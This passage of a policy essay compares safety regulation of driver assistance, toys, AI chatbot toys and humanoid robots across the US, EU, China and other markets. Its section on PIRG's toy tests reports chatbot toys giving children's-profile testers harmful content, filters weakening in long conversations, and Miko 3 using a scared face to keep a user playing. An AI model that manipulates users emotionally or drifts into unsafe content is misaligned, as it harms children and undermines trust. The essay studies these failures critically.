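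Buyers in South-East Asia will have a rating, but it measures how well a car completes driving tasks without the driver's help. ASEAN NCAP's *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026) scores cars out of 100 on public roads, for tasks such as joining a motorway or crossing a junction. A car gets full marks for a task if it finishes without asking the driver for help, usually 60% if it properly hands control back to the driver, and nothing if it fails without warning. A car that changes lanes by itself scores higher than one that asks the driver to confirm.

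This assessment doesn't score how well a car monitors its driver. Penalties for faults such as speeding or running a red light are capped at 12 points in total, so a car that completes every task but incurs the maximum penalty still scores 88, above the 80 needed for the top grade. A car that collides, however, loses all the points for that test. The protocol gives carmakers a good reason to build capable systems, but a very capable system can also lead drivers to stop paying attention.

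A government with few experts could instead require an R171 approval, much as Jordan accepts certificates from elsewhere. This would cost little, and makers that sell in Europe already have approvals for their European versions. It would be harder to ensure that the car at the port runs the approved software and still does after the next update. R171's 2026 revision requires makers to follow UN rules on identifying and updating software, which would give an inspector a version number to check.

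## Toys, from lead paint to chatbots

A toy's paint, unlike a car's driver-assistance software, stays the same after sale, so one laboratory test can settle whether it contains too much lead. In 2007 too few companies were running that test. In June the American company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys, and in August Mattel recalled a similar number of Fisher-Price toys worldwide. Chinese factories had used leaded paint on both. The United States had limited lead in paint since 1978, but the recalls showed that the limit was not being enforced.

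Mattel's largest recall that summer, of about 18 million toys, had a different cause. Mattel's own design was at fault, because small magnets could come loose and injure a child who swallowed them. In September a Mattel executive apologised to China for the damage to the country's reputation.

### What governments did about lead

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became US law in August 2008. It cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and added a limit for lead anywhere in a children's product, which fell to 100 parts per million in 2011. American makers and importers must now also send samples to an independent laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts, and certify, based on the results, that the toy complies. The same rule applies to American and imported toys.

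Small American toymakers objected most, because a test costs about the same however many toys they sell. A $500 test adds $2.50 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 200 wooden horses, but only a quarter of a cent in a batch of 200,000. In 2011 Congress excused very small makers from some of the outside testing, though not from the test for lead paint. This loosened the rule, but the pressure came from home workshops that objected to the cost of testing.

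In 2009 the European Union replaced its toy law with a directive that tightened the limits on chemicals but still let makers of most toys declare compliance themselves. China agreed with the United States in September 2007 to stop the use of lead paint on toys exported there, and its authorities suspended the export licences of more than 700 toy factories in Guangdong. China therefore acted first on toys for foreign children, much as its exporters adapted to RoHS before China adopted similar rules.

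### Whether lead violations fell

The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. Toys probably did improve, since the CPSC's budget grew in those years and weaker enforcement is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The counts don't show how much of the drop came from compulsory testing and how much from the scandal itself, which had cost Mattel and its suppliers a great deal of money.

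Some toys still contain too much lead. For the consumer group PIRG's yearly toy report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reviewed the CPSC's violation notices from the first half of 2025. Of 498 toy shipments with violations, 65 contained too much lead and another 11 had too much lead in their paint. Lead paint, the cause of the 2007 recalls, thus accounted for about 2% of the notices. In October 2025 one company recalled about 98,350 plastic eggs because the toy aeroplane inside contained too much lead.

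These notices are a poor measure of how common lead is, because the CPSC does not publish how many shipments it inspected and passed. China was the origin in 89% of the cases with a known origin, but 62 notices named no country, so its true share lies between 78% and 90%. The toy industry usually puts China's share of all toys sold in the United States at nearly 80%, so Chinese toys may be somewhat over-represented among the violations, or not at all.

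Murray and colleagues accept that toys are much safer than they were decades ago. So far this fits the optimistic prediction fairly well. The largest toy exporter met a stricter rule in its largest market, and the rule held wherever an importer was accountable for the goods. Customs seldom opens parcels posted directly from the factory, and these are the main gap.

### PIRG's conversations with toys

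Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll released in 2015, sent a child's words to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of prewritten lines. Mattel withdrew the doll after complaints about hacking and privacy. Newer toys send the child's words to a language model like the one behind ChatGPT, which composes a new reply each time, so nobody can read every possible reply before the toy goes on sale.

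More than 1,500 companies make AI toys in China alone, according to Murray and colleagues. They bought four toys for their 2025 tests, and one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to work.

| Toy | Price | Marketed for | Language model | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Conversations over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curio Grok (rocket) | $99 | Ages 3–12 | Unclear; OpenAI and Perplexity appear in the fine print | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
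| Miko 3 (robot) | $199 | Ages 5–10 | Not disclosed | Plastic bags, matches | Forgot most of what came before |
| FoloToy Kumma (bear) | $99 | No age given | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Sexually explicit |
| Robot MINI | $97 | No age given | ChatGPT, according to its maker | Could not be tested | Could not be tested |

The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on the two toys with an age setting. In short exchanges, all three working toys tended to avoid mature subjects or refer the user to an adult. In long conversations, Kumma explained in detail a sexual topic that a researcher had raised, then introduced others that nobody had mentioned.

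Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions. Their stronger point is about what the toy itself added, because a child who used one wrong word could have ended up in the same conversation. They also found a problem that has no counterpart in lead testing. When a researcher wanted to stop playing, Miko 3 sometimes tried to prolong the session, once by displaying a scared face and suggesting another activity.

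Only adults tested the toys, using one specimen of each, and the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. A toy that refused everything in the tests could therefore still fail in someone's home. PIRG's Californian branch also overstated the findings somewhat when it told state legislators that all three toys would tell a child where to find dangerous objects "including knives and matches". In the report, only Kumma did so for knives, and the most dangerous objects Grok told testers how to find were plastic bags.

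In December 2025 PIRG added more toys, including the Alilo bunny, and NBC News tested five. One of the five was Miiloo, a plush toy that the Chinese company Miriat marketed for children as young as three. It gave instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife. When asked about Taiwan, it said the island was an inalienable part of China. One toy is thin evidence, but Miiloo apparently followed China's political rules in American homes while following no rules that would protect the child.

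The seven toys in PIRG's 2026 edition did better overall. Daily Voice reports that the two worst were the Alilo bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives, and both toys' filters weakened as conversations went on. Two others, the Curio rocket and a robotic pet called Ropet, had privacy faults. Both listened to nearby talk whenever they were on, and Ropet took photographs unprompted, even in a mode that its maker claims prevents this.

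Two of the seven toys, or 29%, were sexually explicit. Even if PIRG had drawn the toys at random, a sample this small would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. PIRG chose them deliberately, so the results show that such toys are on sale but not how common they are. Child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499.

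### Kumma and its model supplier

PIRG published its findings about FoloToy's Kumma bear on 13 November 2025. OpenAI, which supplied the bear's default model, suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its rules, and FoloToy took its toys off sale and began a safety audit. The repair took weeks, and no government ordered it. When the bear returned, it no longer explained how to start a fire or talked about sex, according to *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026). PIRG's 2026 retest found the same in longer conversations.

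OpenAI's power here extended across borders. By cutting off a toymaker's account, a model supplier can disconnect toys already in children's homes in every country at once, whereas a customs service can stop only toys that have yet to arrive. The supplier's contract with the toymaker works as a product standard, though nobody voted for it. OpenAI's usage policies already required developers to "keep minors safe", and the company told Murray and colleagues that it monitors its services for violations.

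But it acted only after PIRG had published. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as happened with Kumma. It bars children under 13 from its own chatbot but lets other companies put its models into toys for them. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, objects that the AI companies leave the safety work to "unvetted third parties".

A toymaker can also change suppliers. Kumma's owners could already choose other models through a web page, and the bear gave an especially detailed account of how to light a match when it used one from the French company Mistral. If OpenAI's suspension had lasted, FoloToy could have sold the same bear with Mistral's model. Companies can also download some models and run them on their own servers, where no supplier can cut them off.

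The Alilo bunny shows a further limit. Its maker advertised an OpenAI model, but OpenAI said in December 2025 that it could find no relationship with Alilo and was checking whether the company reached its models some other way. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again a year later. Alilo, which had no visible account, did not give way as the toymaker with a direct account had. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the hoverboard case, where the companies with the most to lose responded first.

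### Testing a conversation

An obvious remedy, following the 2008 law, is to require independent laboratories to test what a toy says as well as what it contains, but testing speech takes many more samples. A few samples of paint are enough because paint from one batch is much the same on every toy, whereas a language model's answers vary from day to day. If a toy produces something harmful in 1% of long conversations, a laboratory that holds 20 long conversations with it has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99²⁰). The laboratory needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. If 50,000 children each have one long conversation a day, the same fault reaches about 500 of them daily.

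Three hundred hour-long test conversations are affordable, since at a hypothetical $40 an hour they would cost $12,000, or 24 cents for each of 50,000 toys. But the 2008 law requires a new test after a material change to a product, and a software update to a chatbot is surely material. Ten updates a year would raise the cost to $2.40 per toy, and a toy that lets its owner choose among models needs a separate test for each model. Using other software to hold most of the conversations could cut this cost sharply, though somebody would still have to decide which answers are unfit for a five-year-old.

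### Bans in New York and California

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to keep chatbot toys out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on 24 November 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ban covers the manufacture, distribution and sale of chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, online and in shops. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas shopping season. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation, so a single violation lasting 30 days could bring a $450,000 penalty, though the state may not be able to collect it from a company in Shenzhen.

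California's legislature had passed its own ban with only one vote against across both chambers, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. The text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) applies until January 2031 to toys for children under 16. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees under an existing chatbot law, described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026). American retailers therefore have more to fear from these lawsuits than foreign workshops do.

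California's ban on toys with a "companion chatbot" leaves some room for evasion, because such a chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Miko 3 could not remember a researcher's favourite colour from one question to the next, so its maker might argue that the ban does not apply. Many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. California's lawmakers seem to have anticipated this. An earlier draft covered only toys that the manufacturer designed or intended for children, but the final law also covers toys marketed to them.

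| Place | Rule | Dates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No chatbot toys for ages 12 and under | Five years from February 2027 | Attorney general |
| California | No companion-chatbot toys for under-16s | January 2027 to January 2031 | Injured people, through lawsuits |
| United States (federal) | No standard for AI in toys | Two bills pending | CPSC, for physical hazards |
| European Union | New safety regulation, including AI toys | Fully applicable August 2030 | National authorities |
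| China | Revised standard on chemicals and electrical safety | Since November 2026 | Compulsory certification |

Other states have considered rules short of a ban. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), Maryland's bill would set up a panel to report on AI toys every year from December 2027, but it was unclear in March 2026 whether the bill would pass.

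The federal government has no standard for what a toy may say. The CPSC told Congress that it lacks explicit authority over non-physical hazards such as emotional harm, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (2026). The *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Duckworth supports, passed the Senate Commerce Committee in August, but it gives regulators two years just to produce a joint action plan. A House bill from Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, would ban making, importing or selling children's toys with AI chatbots, starting 180 days after it became law.

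The lack of a federal rule does not look like the result of a race to the bottom. The CPSC attributes it to the limits of its legal powers, and nobody involved has argued that American toymakers need laxer rules to compete with Chinese ones.

### The case against a ban

The Toy Association, which represents about 850 toy manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and prefers to study the toys first, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Its members also stress that every toy sold in the United States must already meet strict safety standards. Those standards cover lead and small parts, but not conversation.

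Toymakers present the toys as playmates that keep children away from screens and can teach them. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved the results of primary pupils learning English. They add that researchers want systems built for particular lessons, whereas most toys today run on general-purpose models. The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, feared that the draft ban defined toys so broadly that it would cover other consumer goods and lead to lawsuits. The legislature later limited the definition to physical products and lowered the age from 18 to 16.

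Sameer Hinduja, who studies young people's use of technology, makes the best case against the bans. A ban treats a toy that gives parents a transcript and deletes its recordings after 90 days the same as a toy that does neither, so companies gain nothing by being careful. It also stops researchers from learning what a year of ordinary use does to a child. He points to researchers at the University of Cambridge who watched 14 young children play with one AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. The researchers asked for enforceable standards and tests with children rather than a ban.

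He also argues that chatbots on phones reach far more children than toys do, and cites his survey in which three in five American teenagers had used one. But the survey covers teenagers, and most of these toys are for much younger children, many of whom have no phone. His main example, Kumma, did improve under public scrutiny, as he wrote in August 2026, but three months later the Alilo bunny failed for the second time under the same scrutiny.

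Supporters of the bans reply that the burden belongs on the companies. Padilla wants to use the four years to write standards. Rachel Franz of the children's group Fairplay warned that the toys displace human contact and play that young children need, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). If Franz is right, a better filter would not help, because even a polite toy would displace that contact and play. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether she is right.

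California's ban cannot produce a California effect before 2031, because it sets no standard that a redesigned chatbot toy could meet. Its effect abroad will come mainly through retailers such as Amazon, which removed several brands before either of the two bans took effect. Some of the unwanted stock may go to countries with no rule on these toys.

### Europe's regulation and China's exporters

Exporters can at least comply with the European Union's rules. Its new toy regulation came into force in January 2026 and applies in full from August 2030. It tightens the limits on chemicals, requires a digital product passport for every toy and brings AI toys under new oversight, according to MLex's *China urges toy exporters to step up compliance* (2026). Makers will have to assess risks to children's mental health as well as physical ones. Until 2030, the Union's toy law remains a 2009 directive,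 which predates language models.

In April 2026 China's market regulator urged toy exporters to start preparing at once. It advised them to trace materials through the whole supply chain and assess risks to children's health and privacy. It warned that those who failed to act could face seizures, fines and loss of the market. The European Union, China's second-largest toy market, bought more than $8 billion of Chinese toys in 2025.

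The notice is good evidence that a large, strict market can prompt a foreign government to act more than four years before a deadline. It is weaker evidence that toys sold elsewhere will be better, because the regulator asked companies to meet European rules for goods going to Europe and made no demand about toys for Nigeria or Peru. Zhu (2025) reports in *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids* that Europe and the United States together take only a little over 40% of China's toy exports, so more than half go to countries that may not check them.

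China's own toy standard is the better sign of upward pressure. The version in force since 1 November 2026 adds requirements for formaldehyde, certain dyes, nitrosamines and allergenic fragrances, and revises those for phthalates, according to UL Solutions' *Toys* (2026). Europe had already restricted most of these, so the written rules have converged, as they did for electronics. Chinese officials may have had domestic reasons for the changes, since the standard protects Chinese children. Chemical limits also tend to spread to other markets through the products made to meet them, as the European limits on lead in electronics did.

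The changes that UL Solutions lists do not cover what a toy says. In November 2025, China's industry ministry promised separate safety standards for AI toys at a press conference where it also promoted them as a growth industry. The domestic market was worth about 24.6 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) in 2024.

In April 2026 China also issued measures on AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users. The December 2025 draft required a guardian's consent before such a service could offer emotional companionship to a minor, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft covered services offered to the public in China, so a toymaker could build the consent screen and the reminder for Chinese families and switch both off in the toys it exports.

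## Humanoid and four-legged robots

A talking toy can harm a child through what it says. A walking robot may run similar software, but it can also fall on someone. Such robots are still rare. Makers shipped around 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), and China has an estimated 85% of the market. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

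Schools and families can now afford the cheapest humanoids, but few of them know anything about robot safety. Unitree's R1 starts at about $4,300 after its June price cut, and in October 2025 the Beijing company Noetix launched Bumi, a humanoid the size of a small child, at 9,998 yuan (about $1,400).

### Why a balancing robot is hard to stop

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. When something goes wrong, a worker presses the emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

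The R1 weighs about 25 kg. If its centre of mass is 65 cm above the floor and it loses power while leaning five degrees, it would hit the floor in about a second. Assuming nothing slows the fall, it would land with about 160 joules of energy, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 2.3 metres. A full-size humanoid can weigh almost three times as much as the R1.

A safer stop would make the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. But kneeling takes a second or two and relies on the software, sensors and motors that may have just failed. Designers can add an independent backup controller, or joints that resist movement without power so that the robot sinks slowly, but both add cost. Four-legged robots are easier to stop on flat ground because they are lower and usually collapse on the spot, but on a staircase an 80 kg robot dog could still slide into people below.

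A robot can injure someone with its force even when it stays upright. The international guidance for robots that work beside people limits steady force on the chest to 140 newtons. A 70 kg humanoid resting half its weight on a person's chest would press with about 340 newtons. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

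The third danger is that makers increasingly train the software that moves the robot instead of writing it line by line, and an update can replace the trained model overnight. To be 95% confident that its robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours of walking, a maker needs about 3,000 hours of testing without a fall, or twelve and a half days with ten robots walking day and night. Strictly speaking, it would have to repeat the test after every update that changes how the robot walks.

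The fourth hazard is that someone may take over the robot remotely and deliberately cause any of the others. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

### The missing standard

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) come close to covering these machines. According to a proposal circulated by the British trade association MTA, the standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the one for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes machines that must balance actively, and the one for personal care robots (ISO 13482) does not cover industrial workplaces. None of the three therefore fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

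ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to close this gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review by the responsible committee's experts. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish it. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, describes the central problem as designing safety systems for machines that can lose their stability.

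The new standard will not cover an R1 in a family's home, because it applies only to industrial environments. In a related draft, ISO defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which would also rule out shops and hotels. The German standards body DIN lists further hazards that the new standard's draft leaves out, including extreme climates and loads such as molten metal.

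Performance standards have moved faster than safety standards. iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes the first international standard for legged robots, which sets tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard lets buyers compare how well robots walk, but a robot that walks well can still injure people.

### Europe's law and China's plan

The European Union regulates robots mainly as machinery. Its new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires makers to assess a machine's risks and keep it from overturning. It also adds duties relevant to robots. For instance, a connection to a remote device must not create a danger, and makers must protect safety software against tampering. The machine must also keep a record of each safety software version for five years after it is installed.

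For most machines, the maker still checks its own product and applies the CE marking. An outside body must take part when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. This seems to cover humanoids, but a maker could argue that its trained model doesn't evolve because it stays fixed between updates, or that walking is an ordinary function and a separate emergency system handles safety. The number of humanoids that need outside assessment will depend on how authorities answer these arguments. The EU has also changed how its AI Act treats machinery.

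In February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a standard system for humanoid robots and AI with a physical body, which sorts the standards China needs into groups, from components to safety and ethics. In an August draft, the ministry proposed a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). It also proposed a unique identifier for every robot, which would help inspectors trace faulty ones. In early December China announced plans for a standard on the ethical design of humanoids, according to China.com.cn's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

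| | China's standard system | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A plan for standards, published in February 2026 | A binding law, applying from 20 January 2027 |
| Covers | Humanoids and other AI with a body | Machinery in general |
| Detail on falling robots | Depends on standards still to come | General duty to keep machines stable |
| Check before sale | None in the plan itself | By the maker, or an outside body in some cases |
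| Robots made for export | Need not meet Chinese standards | Must comply if sold in the EU |

China may soon have very detailed standards, but each will bind makers only if the government makes it mandatory, as it did for driver assistance. Europe has a binding law but no detailed test for falling robots, so for now each maker has to decide for itself what counts as a safe fall. ISO 25785-1 could supply that test, since European standards bodies adopted it as their own project in January 2026. If the Commission then recognises the finished standard, a maker that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the Regulation.

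### What Mornine's certificate covers

AiMOGA, the robotics company of the carmaker Chery, advertises European certification for its humanoid Mornine, which greets customers in car showrooms. Such certification is based on the general rules for machinery and radio equipment, which cover risks including electrical faults, moving parts, interference with other devices and, since August 2025, basic protection of wireless products against hacking.

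These checks benefit showroom visitors. But no European standard for humanoids existed when AiMOGA had Mornine assessed, so a certificate does not show that the robot passed an agreed test for falling near people. It also does not cover what Mornine might tell a customer, or how the robot will move after an update to its trained software. The certificate applies only to the version assessed, so a buyer outside Europe would have to ask whether the robot on offer is the same one. South Africans who saw European safety stars in Chery's car advertising had to ask the same question about its cars.

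### Security flaws in robots already sold

Security researchers have found serious flaws in robots already on the market. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a security flaw in several Unitree humanoids and robot dogs. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of a robot, and the compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers. Another team reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data to servers in China without notifying the user.

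Poor security is enough to explain the first finding, and neither finding proves that a government misused a robot. For someone standing next to the robot, the motive matters less than whether the owner installed the update. Unitree could fix its robots in every country at once, as FoloToy did with its talking bear, but no importing country's rules for legged robots required it to do so by a set date.

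### The American ban

The United States responded to the risk of remote control by excluding new foreign models. The Federal Communications Commission must authorise devices that emit radio signals before they can be sold in the country. On 28 July 2026 it added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) reports that the ban covers a broad range of mobile robots weighing more than 2 kg that use sensors, a network connection and AI software to move by themselves.

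The FCC (2026) gave two reasons, both from a group of government agencies that the White House had convened. Reliance on foreign robots could leave the economy exposed if supplies stopped, and hostile actors could use the robots' connections to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC cited no particular flaw in any robot in its notice. A maker in Hangzhou could in principle answer the security concern by building a more secure robot, but no redesign could answer the supply concern, because the robot would still be foreign.

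The ban applies regardless of the producer's nationality, so it also blocks new Japanese or German models. It has two main exceptions. The Department of War can approve a robot or class of robots that it judges harmless, after the maker applies and supplies information. Already authorised models can stay on sale and in use, and their makers may send them security updates until 2029 (Paganini, 2026, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

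Under the second exception, an American can still buy an older Chinese humanoid but not its successor, even if the successor falls more safely. Unless the FCC extends the deadline, owners may also find it harder to get a fix for a security flaw discovered in 2030.

China protested at once. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that "protectionism does not make the U.S. more competitive", according to Chan. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* reports that the commerce ministry called on Washington to withdraw the measures. The protectionism charge has some force. An analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, told Chan that the ban protects American developers from potential price competition. But the security concern also has some basis, given what researchers had found in Unitree's robots ten months earlier.

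The US import ban may do little commercial damage for now. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expected a "minimal" overall impact because many Chinese suppliers had modest hopes for the American market and see Europe as their main market, according to humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

### China's export licences

Four months later China put its own controls on the trade. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots, parts, software and know-how. China's commerce ministry and customs administration set out the details in *Announcement No. 63* (2026). A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

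| Feature | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
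| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless someone can join them into a machine that the rules cover. The exemption applies to nearly all humanoids, including heavy ones. Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes it to the robots' limited military use. Joint modules designed specially for the controlled robots need a licence if they exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram.

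A ministry spokesperson said the items need a licence because armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the rules. None of the conditions concerns the safety of bystanders. A heavy, fast robot dog is more dangerous to pedestrians than a light one, but the licence does not require the robot to detect them.

Exporters of robots just below the limits must declare the exact specifications, and Chinese customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration. The officers will have to look closely at specifications such as how far a robot can jump. In many importing countries, nobody checks whether the robot stops when a child is in its way.

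The software rules are broader than the hardware rules, covering operating systems, simulators and training systems designed specifically for any type of legged robot, including humanoids. They also cover ten kinds of know-how, including sensors, navigation and human-robot interaction. Stan (2026) reports in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that motion control for basic research is exempt and that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%.

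It is unclear how these rules will apply to updates. A humanoid can be exported from China without a licence, but its operating system is on the list of controlled software. If the ministry treats an update sent to a robot in Madrid as an export of that software, even a security fix might need approval. The promise to approve compliant applications suggests that the fix would be approved, but a delay of weeks could leave strangers able to control the robot in the meantime.

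The new export controls will mostly affect robot dogs and heavy machines. Tian Feng, a Chinese technology commentator, said they would not affect light civilian entertainment robots, according to Eastmoney's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026). The same article shows how much makers depend on foreign buyers. Unitree earned 43.65% of its 2025 revenue abroad, down from more than half in the three previous years. Deep Robotics, which makes robot dogs, earned about 18% abroad. AgiBot's foreign share rose from under 10% in 2025 to nearly 20% in the first half of 2026.

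### Whether makers still need a common standard

A ban removes the reward on which the California effect depends. New Chinese models can no longer enter the United States even if their balance improves, so American regulators have lost a way to influence the companies that make most of the world's humanoids. China's licences could also hinder cooperation, since engineers need to share information about sensors and human-robot interaction to write a test for robots near people.

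However, the ban may have made Europe more influential. If Su is right that Chinese makers are turning there, the Machinery Regulation will apply to a larger share of their exports. American makers also need a standard, because they want to sell to Europe and because their own customers want robots to work outside fenced areas, as humanoids are already starting to do (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). So the pressure for a standard probably remains but has shifted towards Europe. The ISO draft reached its committee stage before the American ban, so its progress up to then is not evidence of the ban's effect.

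Low sales also favour a single version for now. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safer way of falling adds $300 to the cost of each robot and that designing and producing a second, cheaper body costs $5 million. The second body would save money only if a company sold more than about 16,700 robots in markets without a rule, which is more than all makers together shipped in 2025. A company that designs for Europe this year would therefore do best to sell the same body everywhere. But $300 is about 7% of the price of an R1, and a single version will lose its advantage if sales grow as Chinese planners hope. In June 2026 the Chinese government set a goal of being able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units, according to Xinhua.

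China's home market matters more to most of these makers than any foreign market. UBTech, another large maker of humanoids, earned 76% of its 2025 revenue in mainland China, according to Eastmoney. Mandatory Chinese standards would therefore shape the robots more than a European rule could. China is more likely to adopt such standards if a humanoid visibly injures someone, as it did after e-bike batteries injured people.

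### Buyers in other countries

A hotel in Nairobi or a school in Jakarta can import a Chinese humanoid without a Chinese export licence, and usually no local rule covers how the robot should fall or who may update its software. Makers that can no longer sell new models in the United States have more reason to look for customers in such places. Buyers there get low prices, and they may also get hardware designed for European factories, as long as makers sell the same body in every market.

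Importing countries can't count on getting the same software as European buyers. A maker can change a setting to raise the robot's permitted walking speed or shorten the distance it keeps from people, just as a carmaker can delay a warning to the driver. A government could ask for the European declaration of conformity, which would cost it little, just as accepting foreign certificates for cars cost Jordan little. But a declaration for a humanoid gives less assurance than one for a car, because the maker usually signs it without an outside test and has no agreed limit to test against.

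A mine in Zambia that uses an 80 kg robot dog for inspections will need a Chinese licence for its next robot and perhaps for a replacement leg joint. If the licence takes months, the mine may keep using the damaged robot or fit a part from an unknown supplier.

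## The European Union's rules for AI in products

Besides the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's AI Act is relevant to humanoid robots. The Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI of every kind, including the software inside toys, lifts, medical devices and machines. In July 2026, before the Act's rules for products had taken effect, the EU postponed them by a year and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. This loosening matters because the California effect and the Brussels effect both depend on the strict market staying strict.

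### When a product's AI counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions that AI in products must meet to be classed this way. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in an annex to the Act. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

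A safety component is a part that serves to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone enters its cell qualifies because it serves to prevent harm. Lane assistance can qualify even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. Software that recommends music in a toy does not qualify.

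A toy's chatbot is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a toy that frightens or sexualises a small child might count as high-risk. Its maker could argue that conversation is entertainment and that a bad answer injures nobody by itself.

The second condition depends on the product's own safety law. Some of these laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. The European Commission's draft treats the AI in such products as high-risk even if the maker uses this option. For robots, the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation matters again here. If a maker can show that its walking software does not evolve, and nothing else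 in that law requires an outside assessment, the software is not high-risk either.

The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write similar requirements into each sector's rules, so the AI Act has never directly regulated the driver assistance in a BYD.

### What the maker must do

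The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, and design it so that it records events and a person can oversee and stop it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack. After sale, the maker must monitor it and report serious incidents. These are mostly product standards, but the Act also sets quality criteria for training data, which are closer to process standards.

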